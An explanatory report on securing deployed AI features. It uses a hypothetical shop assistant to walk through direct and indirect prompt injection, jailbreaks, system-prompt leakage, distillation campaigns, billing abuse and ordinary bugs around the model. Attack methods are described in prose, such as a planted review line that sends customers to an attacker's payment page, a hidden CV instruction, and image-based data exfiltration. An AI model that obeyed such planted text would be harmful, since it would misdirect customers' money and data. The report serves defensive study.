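# Securing AI features after deployment: how the model, prompt, tools and agents widen the attack surface

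## What is put online when an AI feature ships

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. An AI feature is a part of a live product that uses such a model to read input and produce answers or actions. Examples include customer-service chats, email assistants and coding helpers. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) surveys 22 systems built on language models. The systems come from vendors' documentation and research publications, which use labels such as copilot, workflow and agent for them.

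As Weber points out, a model can only produce text, and other software has to turn that text into a search, a payment or a line on a customer's screen. A company that ships an AI feature therefore also puts online standing instructions, documents and messages for the model to read, tools, often a memory, the program that ties these together, and the code that displays or executes the output. Each of them adds to the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. (This definition follows the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST.) The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, likewise states that every component of a system that acts on its own widens the attack surface.

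### A shop assistant

A hypothetical online shop adds an assistant to its website. The assistant answers customers, looks up orders, reads product reviews and incoming email, issues refunds and sends messages. Customers can reach it through a chat window after logging in, or by emailing the support address. Each new email starts the assistant automatically, with nobody watching. Order lookups go through an outside firm's connector, which combines the shop's records with the couriers' delivery data. The assistant also keeps short notes on each customer so that customers don't have to explain the same problem twice.

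Real products look much like the shop's assistant. Saboo and Dong (2026) built a demonstration agent for returns and refunds in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* and called it a common pattern. Unlike the shop's assistant, their agent can also write and run small programs to calculate deductions.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a logged-in customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked, asks whether other buyers had the same problem, and requests a refund.

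Her message goes first to the harness, the software that surrounds the model, supplies its context, runs its tool calls and applies limits. Context is all the text and images the model reads before it produces its next output. The harness starts the context with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on such things as tone and refund policy. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness whose system prompt has six components: a persona, stored memory, guidance on each tool, facts about the running environment, behavioural rules, and instructions for particular skills. The shop's harness then adds its notes on this customer, followed by the conversation so far and her new message.

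The harness has to assemble the context for every call because, as *Phronix* (2026) explains, a model keeps nothing between calls. Anything the harness leaves out is unavailable to the model at that step. The shop rents its model from an AI company and sends the context to that company over the network. The model can produce different outputs from the same context.

The model first returns a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. This call is for the customer's recent orders. The model never handles a password or a database connection. According to Weber, the surrounding system holds the credentials and the code, runs the call, and can feed the result into the next call to the model. The shop's connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, in which a service describes its functions and how to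 call them. The harness appends the result: one kettle, £40, delivered on Tuesday.

A shop with many thousands of reviews cannot put them all into the context, so it uses retrieval. In the usual method, which Weber describes, the system first splits the reviews into short passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a database. It then converts each incoming question in the same way and adds the passages with the closest numbers to the context. The language model plays no part in choosing them. In a newer variant, the model runs the search itself, as a tool, and decides what to look for. Some products also add a probe at this point, a detector that checks content for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

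Several reviewers mention cracks. The model then produces a second tool call, for a £40 refund, and a third, for a confirmation email. The assistant has now acted as an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading the results until the task ends. Weber applies "agent" to any component that answers a prompt, with or without tools, while NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) reserves "AI agent system" for at least one model plus software that gives it tools and some discretion in using them.

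Writers on harness design also disagree about how much the harness should check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves all reasoning to the model and has the harness carry out its calls in a restricted environment without reviewing the decisions behind them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists a verification and governance layer as one of the harness's six components. When a model issues refunds, harness code can protect the shop's money by comparing each amount with the price of the order before paying it. A system prompt instruction never to exceed that price gives weaker protection, because system prompts are, according to Saboo and Dong, soft constraints that an attacker can get around.

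The harness then saves a note ("kettle arrived cracked, refunded") for future conversations. Finally, the model writes its reply, and the website's code turns it into something a browser can show. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) lists this last step separately among the points that need security controls. If the code displays the reply without cleaning it first, the reply can run a script in the customer's browser or make the browser fetch an image from a web address that contains private data. The image request is a form of exfiltration, which means sending private data out to an attacker. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a widely used list of security risks, compares careless handling of output to giving users indirect access to extra functions.

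### Who can write to each part

Security engineers look at a system like this by asking who can put something into each part and what that part can then affect.

| Part | In the shop assistant | Who can write to it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rented from an AI company | The AI company; to a small degree, anyone whose text it trained on | Nothing directly, but its output selects the tool calls |
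| System prompt | Tone, refund policy, rules | The shop's developers | The model, on every request |
| User's message | Chat text | Any customer with an account | The model's context |
| Retrieved content | Reviews, incoming email | Anyone who posts a review or knows the support address | The model's context |
| Tools | Order lookup, review search, refunds, messages | The shop's developers; for order lookup, the outside firm | Order records, the shop's money, customers' inboxes |
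| Memory | Notes on customers | The assistant, drawing on whatever it has read | The context of later conversations |
| Harness | The program that runs the loop | The shop's developers and the authors of any framework they use | Every other part, including the credentials |
| Output code | Chat window, email template | The shop's developers | Customers' browsers and mail programs |

A stranger who posts a review has no access to the refund tool, but the review can enter the model's context and influence whether the model calls the tool.

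The usual way to analyse such a path is to mark its trust boundaries, the lines between areas of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises that calls across a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and that the receiving side may need to validate or block the data. The shop can draw a clear line between the public, who write reviews, and the payment system, but there is no such line inside the model's context. The system prompt, the customer's message and the reviews all arrive there as one text, and Díaz and colleagues note that current models do not rigorously separate them.

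Brauchler (2025) concludes in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* that developers can trust a model exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives. The shop should therefore treat any tool call the assistant makes after reading a review as though the reviewer might have asked for it. Taken literally, this rule would stop the assistant from refunding the cracked kettle on its own after checking what other buyers said, and few shops would accept that in every case. The rule is still a good way to find the dangerous spots in a design.

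Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, starts from a ranking of whose instructions should take priority when they conflict: the developer's, then those of the operator who runs the product, then the user's, and last those from the environment, meaning whatever the system reads while it works. According to Chu, most agent software departs from this ranking by implicitly treating material from the environment as highly trustworthy. The result is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component that is led to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. For example, an order lookup for the kettle customer needs access only to her orders.

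Chu also divides the attack surface into seven layers, each with its own trust boundary. The shop's rented model belongs to the foundation layer, its planning to the cognitive layer and its customer notes to the memory layer. Refunds and lookups belong to the tool execution layer. The ecosystem layer holds installed components such as the connector, and the governance layer holds the logs and the people answerable for them. The layer for coordination between agents is empty because the shop runs only one. The scheme is useful for deciding where to place controls. Chu argues that a control that inspects a single layer cannot detect an attack that lies wholly in another. This follows almost directly from how Chu defines the layers, and real attacks can cross them, as when a planted sentence enters through a tool and ends up in memory. The argument is still a good reason to check which layers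 a filter inspects.

### The same job done by a web form

Before the assistant, the shop handled returns with a web form. The customer picked an order from a list, chose a reason from a menu and pressed a button. The form accepted only an order number, one of six reasons and a date. The code behind it could take only a few paths, so a programmer could list and test them all.

A web form can accept free text, such as comments, but correctly written software stores and displays that text without ever treating it as an instruction. Many programmers have failed to ensure this, which allows SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form field runs as a command to the database. Such attacks have been around for nearly thirty years, but parameterised queries reliably prevent them by passing the user's text separately from the command. David C (2025), of the UK's National Cyber Security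 Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the database engine can then never interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains. No equivalent exists for a model's context, and David C suspects that none ever will.

Free text helps determine what the assistant does. A customer's complaint, a review or an email can each make the assistant more or less likely to call the refund function, and no programmer can list every text that would do so. The tools it calls are still ordinary code. The refund function takes an order number and an amount, as the old form did, and the shop can check both in the same way. NIST's request for information notes that agent systems share some risks with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms, and also face new ones.

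### Three attackers

The most obvious attacker is the user. Anyone with an account can use the shop's assistant, and a customer may want a refund they aren't owed, another customer's address, or free use of an expensive model for something unrelated to the shop. Chu calls this attacker a semi-trusted principal, meaning someone with legitimate but limited access. A direct prompt injection is a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training was meant to prevent.

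An attacker needs no account to post a review or send an email that the assistant later reads. Planting instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else is called indirect prompt injection. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) calls the capability behind this attack resource control, the power to modify documents or web pages that a model will read at run time. Chu classifies attacks by the time between planting and effect, and a planted instruction that reaches the assistant's notes can take effect weeks later in another session.

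The sender of an email can be either of these two attackers, depending on whose request the assistant is serving when it reads the email. A customer who emails about her own order is a user, just as she would be in chat. If the assistant reads the same email while helping another customer, the email is outside content. It is harder to establish who is making a request by email than by chat, because a chat session comes with a login and an email only with an address.

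A supplier of a tool or component can attack from inside the system, and so can anyone who breaks into the supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes a hypothetical case close to the shop's. An organisation adds an outside scheduling component to its support agent and grants it broad access at start-up, without a thorough review. An attacker who compromises the component uses permissions that nobody checks again, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an industry brief, adds that a compromised tool can run malicious code and that everything it returns goes into the model's context. The brief divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, toolmakers, the outside services that agents deal with, and users. The shop, for example, can restrict what its connector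 can access, but it cannot retrain the model it rents.

These attackers also differ in how much they can learn from failure. Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker's goal is met, and the two figures can differ widely. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. An adaptive attacker, who revises each attempt after seeing how the system responded, can do better. The person typing in the shop's chat window sees every reply within seconds, but an attacker who writes a review usually sees nothing unless the attack itself sends something back.

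## What anyone who can reach the feature can try

Anyone who can use the shop's chat window can try to override the model's instructions, find out what they are, copy the model's abilities, run up the shop's bill, or find ordinary bugs in the code around the model. They don't need a stolen password or help from inside the company.

### Overriding instructions and breaking safety rules

In a direct prompt injection, the customer sends a message that conflicts with the shop's system prompt. The customer might press for a refund outside the policy, or ask for help with a school essay. AI companies train their models to give the developer's text priority over the user's, so the model usually follows the shop's rules. But no code enforces that priority, and training and filters make attacks succeed less often but don't stop them all.

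Someone who sends a jailbreak wants output that the AI company trained the model not to produce for anyone, such as help with making a weapon. A single message can attempt both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, but Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has argued for keeping the two apart. The distinction matters to the shop because it largely determines who can fix the problem. The essay request breaks no safety rule, and the same model would be right to answer it in a homework app. Only the shop knows that its assistant should stick to kettles, so only the shop can set that limit. The AI company is responsible for the rule against weapons advice, and the shop can do little more than choose a resistant model and screen what goes in and out.

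*Amazon Rufus AI*, by the security company Tenable, describes a jailbreak of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, that Tenable reported to Amazon. Tenable warns that risks can reappear even after a company has fixed the weaknesses behind them. It also recommends the kind of detection products that security companies sell, but the warning is plausible regardless, because a fix that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may not block others.

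The loss from direct injection depends mostly on what the assistant can do. Checking each refund against the price of the order stops a customer from getting the model to refund £400 for a £40 kettle. A customer who claims a refund for an undamaged kettle is harder to stop, because code can't check whether the kettle is cracked. Shops have the same problem with human staff, and the same remedies work: asking for a photo, waiting for the return, or limiting how many refunds a customer can have in a year.

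An attacker can also use a chatbot to harm strangers. Many chatbots, with or without a language model, will email a transcript of the conversation. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* shows how an attacker can misuse this kind of function to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. These emails come from the shop's real address. The shop can prevent most of this by sending transcripts only to the address on the customer's account.

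### Secrets and permissions in the system prompt

A customer can simply ask the assistant what its instructions are. The system prompt is in the model's context, so the model can repeat or summarise it. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. Developers often add an instruction to keep the prompt confidential, but the model may not follow it, as with any other instruction in the prompt.

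A filter on the assistant's replies can catch a word-for-word copy of the system prompt but may miss a paraphrase. Customers can also work out some rules without seeing the prompt. If the prompt includes a rule to approve refunds below £50 without a photo, two customers who ask for £45 and £55 can compare their replies and guess the threshold. Some chatbot plugins send the system prompt through the visitor's browser, where anyone with a little technical knowledge can read it.

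The harm from a leak depends on what the developers wrote in the prompt. Advice on tone is useless to an attacker, but a database password may be very useful, and the rule that triggers a fraud check is useful to a fraudster. OWASP, whose list of risks has a separate entry for system prompt leakage, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret. The shop should keep passwords in the harness and write the prompt assuming that customers will read it.

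Permissions need a check outside the model. A system prompt may tell the model to discuss an order only with the person who placed it, but the model can't verify who is typing from text alone. Because the customer has logged in to the website, a safe order lookup takes the account number from the login, ignores any name or customer number the model supplies, and returns only that account's orders. Even if an attacker gets the model to ignore its instructions, it can't reveal another customer's address, because the address never enters the context.

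Tenable (2026) reported that Chat AI, a Yuma AI chatbot used by several online shops, lacked such a check. Without logging in, anyone could give the chatbot a customer's email address or an order number and see what that customer had bought and their shipping address. The attacker didn't need to override any instructions, because giving customers this information was part of the chatbot's normal job. Tenable listed no known solution. The flaw is serious because, for example, an abusive former partner who already knows the victim's email address could use it to find out where they live.

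Since a sender can forge an email address, the kettle shop could answer emails about orders with a link to the customer's account page instead of the order details.

### Copying the model through its answers

Anyone who wants to build a competing model can use a strong model's answers to large numbers of ordinary questions. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to the strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to assign a higher probability to each successive piece of those answers. The teacher's weights, the numbers that training produced, never leave its owner's computers. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation becomes an attack when a competitor does it covertly and against the owner's terms, usually through fake accounts.

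The AI company Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all about its own model, Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Its *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. For May to July, it attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. For 14 days of July, it attributes over 12.1 million to DeepSeek.

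Per-account limits do little against campaigns of this kind. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 requests per account, or one every 100 seconds, and a programmer with a busy coding agent could generate similar traffic. The pattern only becomes visible when accounts are compared. In February Anthropic described synchronised timing, shared payment methods and variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times.

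Banning accounts does not stop the copying for long either. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

The US government makes similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

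Outsiders cannot check the counts, because only the AI companies hold the logs. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and cites the campaigns as an argument for US export controls on chips. It says it based its attributions on evidence including internet addresses and, in Moonshot's case, request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. The claim that large-scale copying took place seems well supported, but the details about particular models deserve more caution.

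The copying also exposed other people's data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some requests contained live passwords and internal company code. A shop that rents a model therefore has reason to ask where its customers' messages go.

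Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods mainly protect the model's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer. 许's Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) lists the main parts: tighter control over who can retrieve the reasoning, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying.

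The same article reports a test of how much seeing the full reasoning helps a distiller. A student model that Anthropic trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full reasoning makes the copy worse, but a distiller who gets only summaries can still build a capable model.

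These defences have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers, who were paying customers. Its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, according to 许, which could still mean almost 1,000 in every million. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This is more troubling for honest users, because someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it, while someone whose request is blocked knows that something went wrong. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing information between companies. Both measures carry less of this risk.

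The kettle shop has little of its own to copy unless it has trained a model on private data. Its account with the AI company is a more likely target. Anthropic reports that resellers often use stolen API keys, the passwords that let software call a model, and that some of these keys belong to legitimate companies.

### Running up the bill

AI companies charge by the token, and they charge more for what the model writes than for what it reads. An attacker can therefore cost the shop money just by making the assistant read and write a lot of text. Some attackers do this out of malice, while others want free use of an expensive model.

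Suppose that the shop pays $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. One customer message leads to four calls to the model, as the assistant looks up the order, searches the reviews and so on. Each call reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500. The message then costs:

- 40,000 tokens read × $3 per million = $0.12
- 2,000 tokens written × $15 per million = $0.03

That comes to 15 cents per message, which is cheap for customer service. But a simple script that sends a message every two seconds for eight hours overnight would send 14,400 messages and cost the shop $2,160. With a limit of 50 messages per account per day, one account can cost the shop at most $7.50 a day, and the attacker would need 288 accounts to run up the same bill.

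Long conversations are a less obvious expense, because the harness resends the whole conversation with every call. If each turn adds *t* tokens and needs one call, the model processes *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns. At 500 tokens per turn, a 100-turn conversation contains 50,000 tokens, but the model processes about 2.5 million in total. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the bill, but it still grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A cap on conversation length is therefore worth having as well as a cap on the number of messages.

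The shop should also limit the length of each message and reply, and the number of tool calls per request. Its support inbox needs separate limits, because every email starts the assistant and an attacker can invent any number of sender addresses. A fixed daily budget protects the shop from a huge bill, but an attacker who uses it up early in the day shuts off the assistant for everyone else. It is better to set an alarm that goes off at a lower level of spending, and to switch to the old web form when the budget runs out.

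A shop that rents Claude could have to pay even for a stranger's failed jailbreaks. According to 许, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block since 24 September 2026, if the safeguard's rate of wrong blocks is under 0.1 per cent.

A stolen API key is worse than a busy script because the thief bypasses the shop's website and its limits. The shop should keep the key on its own server, never in code that the browser downloads, and set a spending limit on the key with the AI company.

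### Ordinary bugs around the model

Rehme, Piontek and Marx, of the security firm SRLabs, argue that the most severe flaws in companies' AI assistants often have nothing to do with prompt injection. Companies launch these services in days or weeks, and the quality of the code around the model suffers. In a routine review of a large organisation's public assistant, the researchers found the address of its back-end server in the code that the web page loads. The browser needs this address to send messages, but exposing it becomes dangerous if the programmers assumed that only their own chat page would use it. An attacker can send messages directly to the server, which will answer them if it does not check for a login.

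Some chat pages also keep the conversation history in the browser and send it back with each new message. If the server accepts that history unchecked, a user can change the assistant's earlier replies, and the model will treat the forged replies as its own. Storing the history on the server prevents this.

Companies sometimes make it hard for outsiders to report such vulnerabilities. The security firm Pen Test Partners found several in train operator Eurostar's public chatbot. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), the researchers say Eurostar then told them that others could view their actions as blackmail.

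Some servers are open to the internet by mistake. Moltbot is an AI agent that people run themselves and connect to their accounts. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly showed an attacker could get into someone's Moltbot through any of its processes exposed to the public internet. The attacker could then reach everything the owner had connected, including messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Encryption protects messages in transit, but not once the owner has given an agent access to the readable text. Owners can prevent this attack by requiring a password and closing the server to outside connections, and a company can scan its own addresses from outside for forgotten servers.

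On 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron combined two ordinary flaws to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. One was a memory error in an image-handling library used by OpenAI's public forum, and the other was a fault in the company's single sign-on, the system that lets one login open several services. The accounts gave the researchers access to OpenAI's internal code (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, *Hacking OpenAI*, 2026). To prove this without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to submit a proposed change to the company's main code repository. Neither flaw was in a language model, but the attack reached the source code because the employees had connected their AI accounts to other systems.

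SQL injection can also arrive through the chat window. When a customer types an order number, the model copies it into a tool call, and the order lookup uses it to search the database. If the lookup is badly written, the attack works as it would through a web form. The model can't be relied on to block it, because it may pass on whatever the customer typed. As with a web form, the remedy is to use parameterised queries. The lookup can also reject anything that isn't formatted like an order number.

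Attackers can link several weaknesses together. *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) covers a July announcement by Rein Security, a security vendor. Rein says it found a five-stage chain of weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant that could let attackers bypass security controls and reach back-end actions through the public interface. Rein did not name the retailer, so outsiders cannot confirm the finding, and a security vendor benefits from publicizing alarming cases. The account is still believable because other researchers have found many of the individual flaws. An attacker needs every stage to work, so the retailer could have stopped the attack at any of the five. The best place for a check is the back-end action itself, because a check there works however the attacker reached it.

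### Counts of recorded vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue lists publicly known software flaws, each called a CVE. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* is a study of CVEs in AI systems by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, which sells security products. They found 6,086 from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. That was 34.6 per cent more than in 2024, while CVEs of all kinds rose by 17.9 per cent.

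| Category | CVEs, 2018–2025 | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors and AI hardware | 3,127 | 18.0% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 32.9% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | 45.1% |
| Model serving and security | 876 | 40.3% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 27.0% |
| Agents | 363 | 40.5% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 46.5% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 38.2% |

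The categories overlap, so the rows add up to more than 6,086. About half of the flaws are in graphics processors and other hardware, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have to maintain. The categories most relevant to the shop are smaller but growing faster. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of flaws rose from 419 to 756 in language-model tools and from 74 to 263 in agents. MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the shared standard, had 95 flaws in 2025 and almost none before.

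Most of the flaws are familiar types. Among the 664 entries with a recorded type, the most common was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code in someone else's browser. Code injection was second and missing authorisation was fifth.

A CVE records that somebody found a flaw, whether or not anyone has used it. The growth in CVE counts therefore does not show that attackers are following AI into live products, although Girnus and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. The counts also depend heavily on how hard people look for flaws. AI-related CVEs jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. Girnus and colleagues selected the AI-related CVEs using a keyword search followed by a language model's judgement, and another team could reasonably have selected a different set.

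For a company with a chat assistant, the larger gap is that the CVE catalogue mostly covers products that many organisations install. If the kettle shop's own programmers forget a login check on the chat server, the mistake will not normally receive a CVE number, and no supplier update will fix it.

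## How instructions hidden in content reach the model

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the shop's assistant will read later, while it is working for somebody else. The attacker never opens the chat window, whereas a customer who attacks the assistant through it has to log in and type.

### From a review to a tool call

Suppose a stranger posts a review of the shop's best-selling kettle. Most of it is ordinary, but in one sentence the stranger instructs any AI model that reads the review to send customers to the stranger's own payment page. The website stores the review like any other. The review is harmless to ordinary software because it contains no code and the database holds it safely as text.

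A few days later, a customer asks the assistant whether other buyers' kettles cracked. The retrieval system picks the passages closest in meaning to her question, including one from the stranger's review. The harness adds them to the context alongside the system prompt and her message, and the model generates its output from all of this text. It will probably summarise the reviews, but it may follow the stranger's instruction and put the link in its reply, or use the messaging tool to email it to her. A tool call caused by planted text has the same format as any other, so the harness runs it with the shop's own credentials.

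The login check on order lookups doesn't prevent this. The customer is logged in, so the lookup correctly returns her orders and address, and the planted text can then influence what the model does with them. The check does limit the loss to one customer at a time.

The attack can fail if a moderator deletes the review, the retrieval system never selects it, or the model ignores the instruction. But unless it is deleted, the review stays on the site, and the attack can succeed any time the system retrieves it. If the stranger's single review enters 10,000 conversations and the model follows the instruction in one out of every thousand, about ten customers receive the link.

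David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a similar attack on a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV that gets the model to approve them for interview. The candidate does this without access to the recruiter's software.

### From GPT-3 to the NCSC's warning

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoning a translation because the text contained an instruction to do something else. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Jon Cefalu had already reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, according to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's bot publish absurd and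 threatening messages.

Willison hoped at first that AI companies would let developers send instructions and data separately, as databases do. In an April 2023 update, he wrote that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

The early examples mostly involved people playing with a model or bot directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the attacker and the user are different people, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. For example, text on a web page that was invisible to a human visitor could steer Bing Chat when it read the page for that visitor. They also pointed out that an attacker could deliver instructions by email or in an image, or get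 a user to copy and paste them. An email assistant that both reads and sends messages could spread an attack from one inbox to the next.

The NCSC first warned about prompt injection in August 2023, in blog posts covered by The Next Web's *LLMs prone to data poisoning and prompt injection risks, UK authority warns* (2023). Some headlines at the time presented it as a new kind of SQL injection. In December 2025, David C argued that this comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix.

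### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

In a parameterised query, a programmer sends the database a command with a gap, such as "find the order with number ___", and sends the customer's text separately to fill it. The database treats that text only as a value to compare with order numbers.

A model's context doesn't separate instructions from data. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and it processes the shop's rules and a stranger's review in the same way. Developers can label the review as data, train the model to favour instructions from the developer, or screen the review for suspicious content. David C argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't contain it. A label is more text in the context, so it changes how likely the model is to follow instructions in the review but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

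*I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) had already made part of this case. It quotes another engineer's observation that fixes for older injection attacks correct syntax errors, but instructions to a model have no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that a developer who finds a prompt that seems safe must start again with each new version of the model. This is a problem for the kettle shop, which rents its model and may not control when the AI company replaces it.

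David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, as the shop does when its order lookup takes the account number from the login. The shop can't fix the model the same way, because the model has to read the review to answer the question, and anything it reads can affect what it does. David C therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a model if the remaining risk is too high.

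He also fears a wave of breaches as companies build models into most of their software, similar to the peak of SQL injection around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. He says SQL injection is now rare in websites, but across all software it still ranked second in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. If programmers still leave out an easy and complete fix, they are unlikely to be more thorough in applying a collection of partial fixes for prompt injection.

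### How far the argument reaches

Experiments support the claim that nothing enforces a boundary inside the model. Chat models use labels to mark which parts of the context come from the developer, the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels determine which source the model attributes text to. They trained a classifier to recognise the labels from the model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that it could learn only the labels' effect. When they then gave the model text whose style conflicted with its label, the internal activity mostly matched the style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion about the source was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

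The same paper shows that an attack can fail even when the boundary is missing. When the researchers hid a standard injection in a web page that an agent had to summarise, it worked in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on most of the models, and in 26 per cent on one. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to recognise familiar attacks. If so, the low rates are a poor guide to how often unfamiliar attacks would succeed.

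Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn David C's suspicion into a theorem. Their proof has three steps. First, a model can't always recover where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible detector, looking at the model's internal representation of a piece of text, misjudges its source with probability

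*P* = ½ (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how little the two kinds of text overlap in that representation. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are indistinguishable. At a *TV* of 0.98, for example, the detector is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Second, untrusted text enters the calculations that lead to tool calls, because the model combines information from all parts of its context. Third, training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can express the same content in infinitely many ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no method working only inside such a model can guarantee complete protection.

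The theorem relies on an unproven assumption and an extremely strict standard of protection. The overlap is certain for single words, since "the" has the same starting representation in a system prompt and in a review. But a working model's decisions depend on later representations, which also reflect position and surrounding text, and the paper assumes that these overlap without proving it. The standard requires the probability of every tool call to stay exactly the same when somebody re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. A model whose chance of sending a wrong refund rose from one in a billion to two in a billion would fail this standard, even though the shop would be very happy with so low a risk.

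*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related limit for filters that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, and small changes in a prompt cause only small changes in the filter's output, it can't make every unsafe prompt safe. The basic result guarantees only that one borderline prompt gets through, and that prompt might be harmless. Under a further condition, a region of unsafe prompts gets through.

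A different kind of model might separate instructions from data better. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the list of numbers representing each word of data, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating the most expensive stage of training, and the resulting models separated instructions from data better even without special safety training. David C's claim is therefore about current models. But ASIDE isn't equivalent to a parameterised query, because the model still has to learn how to treat the two forms.

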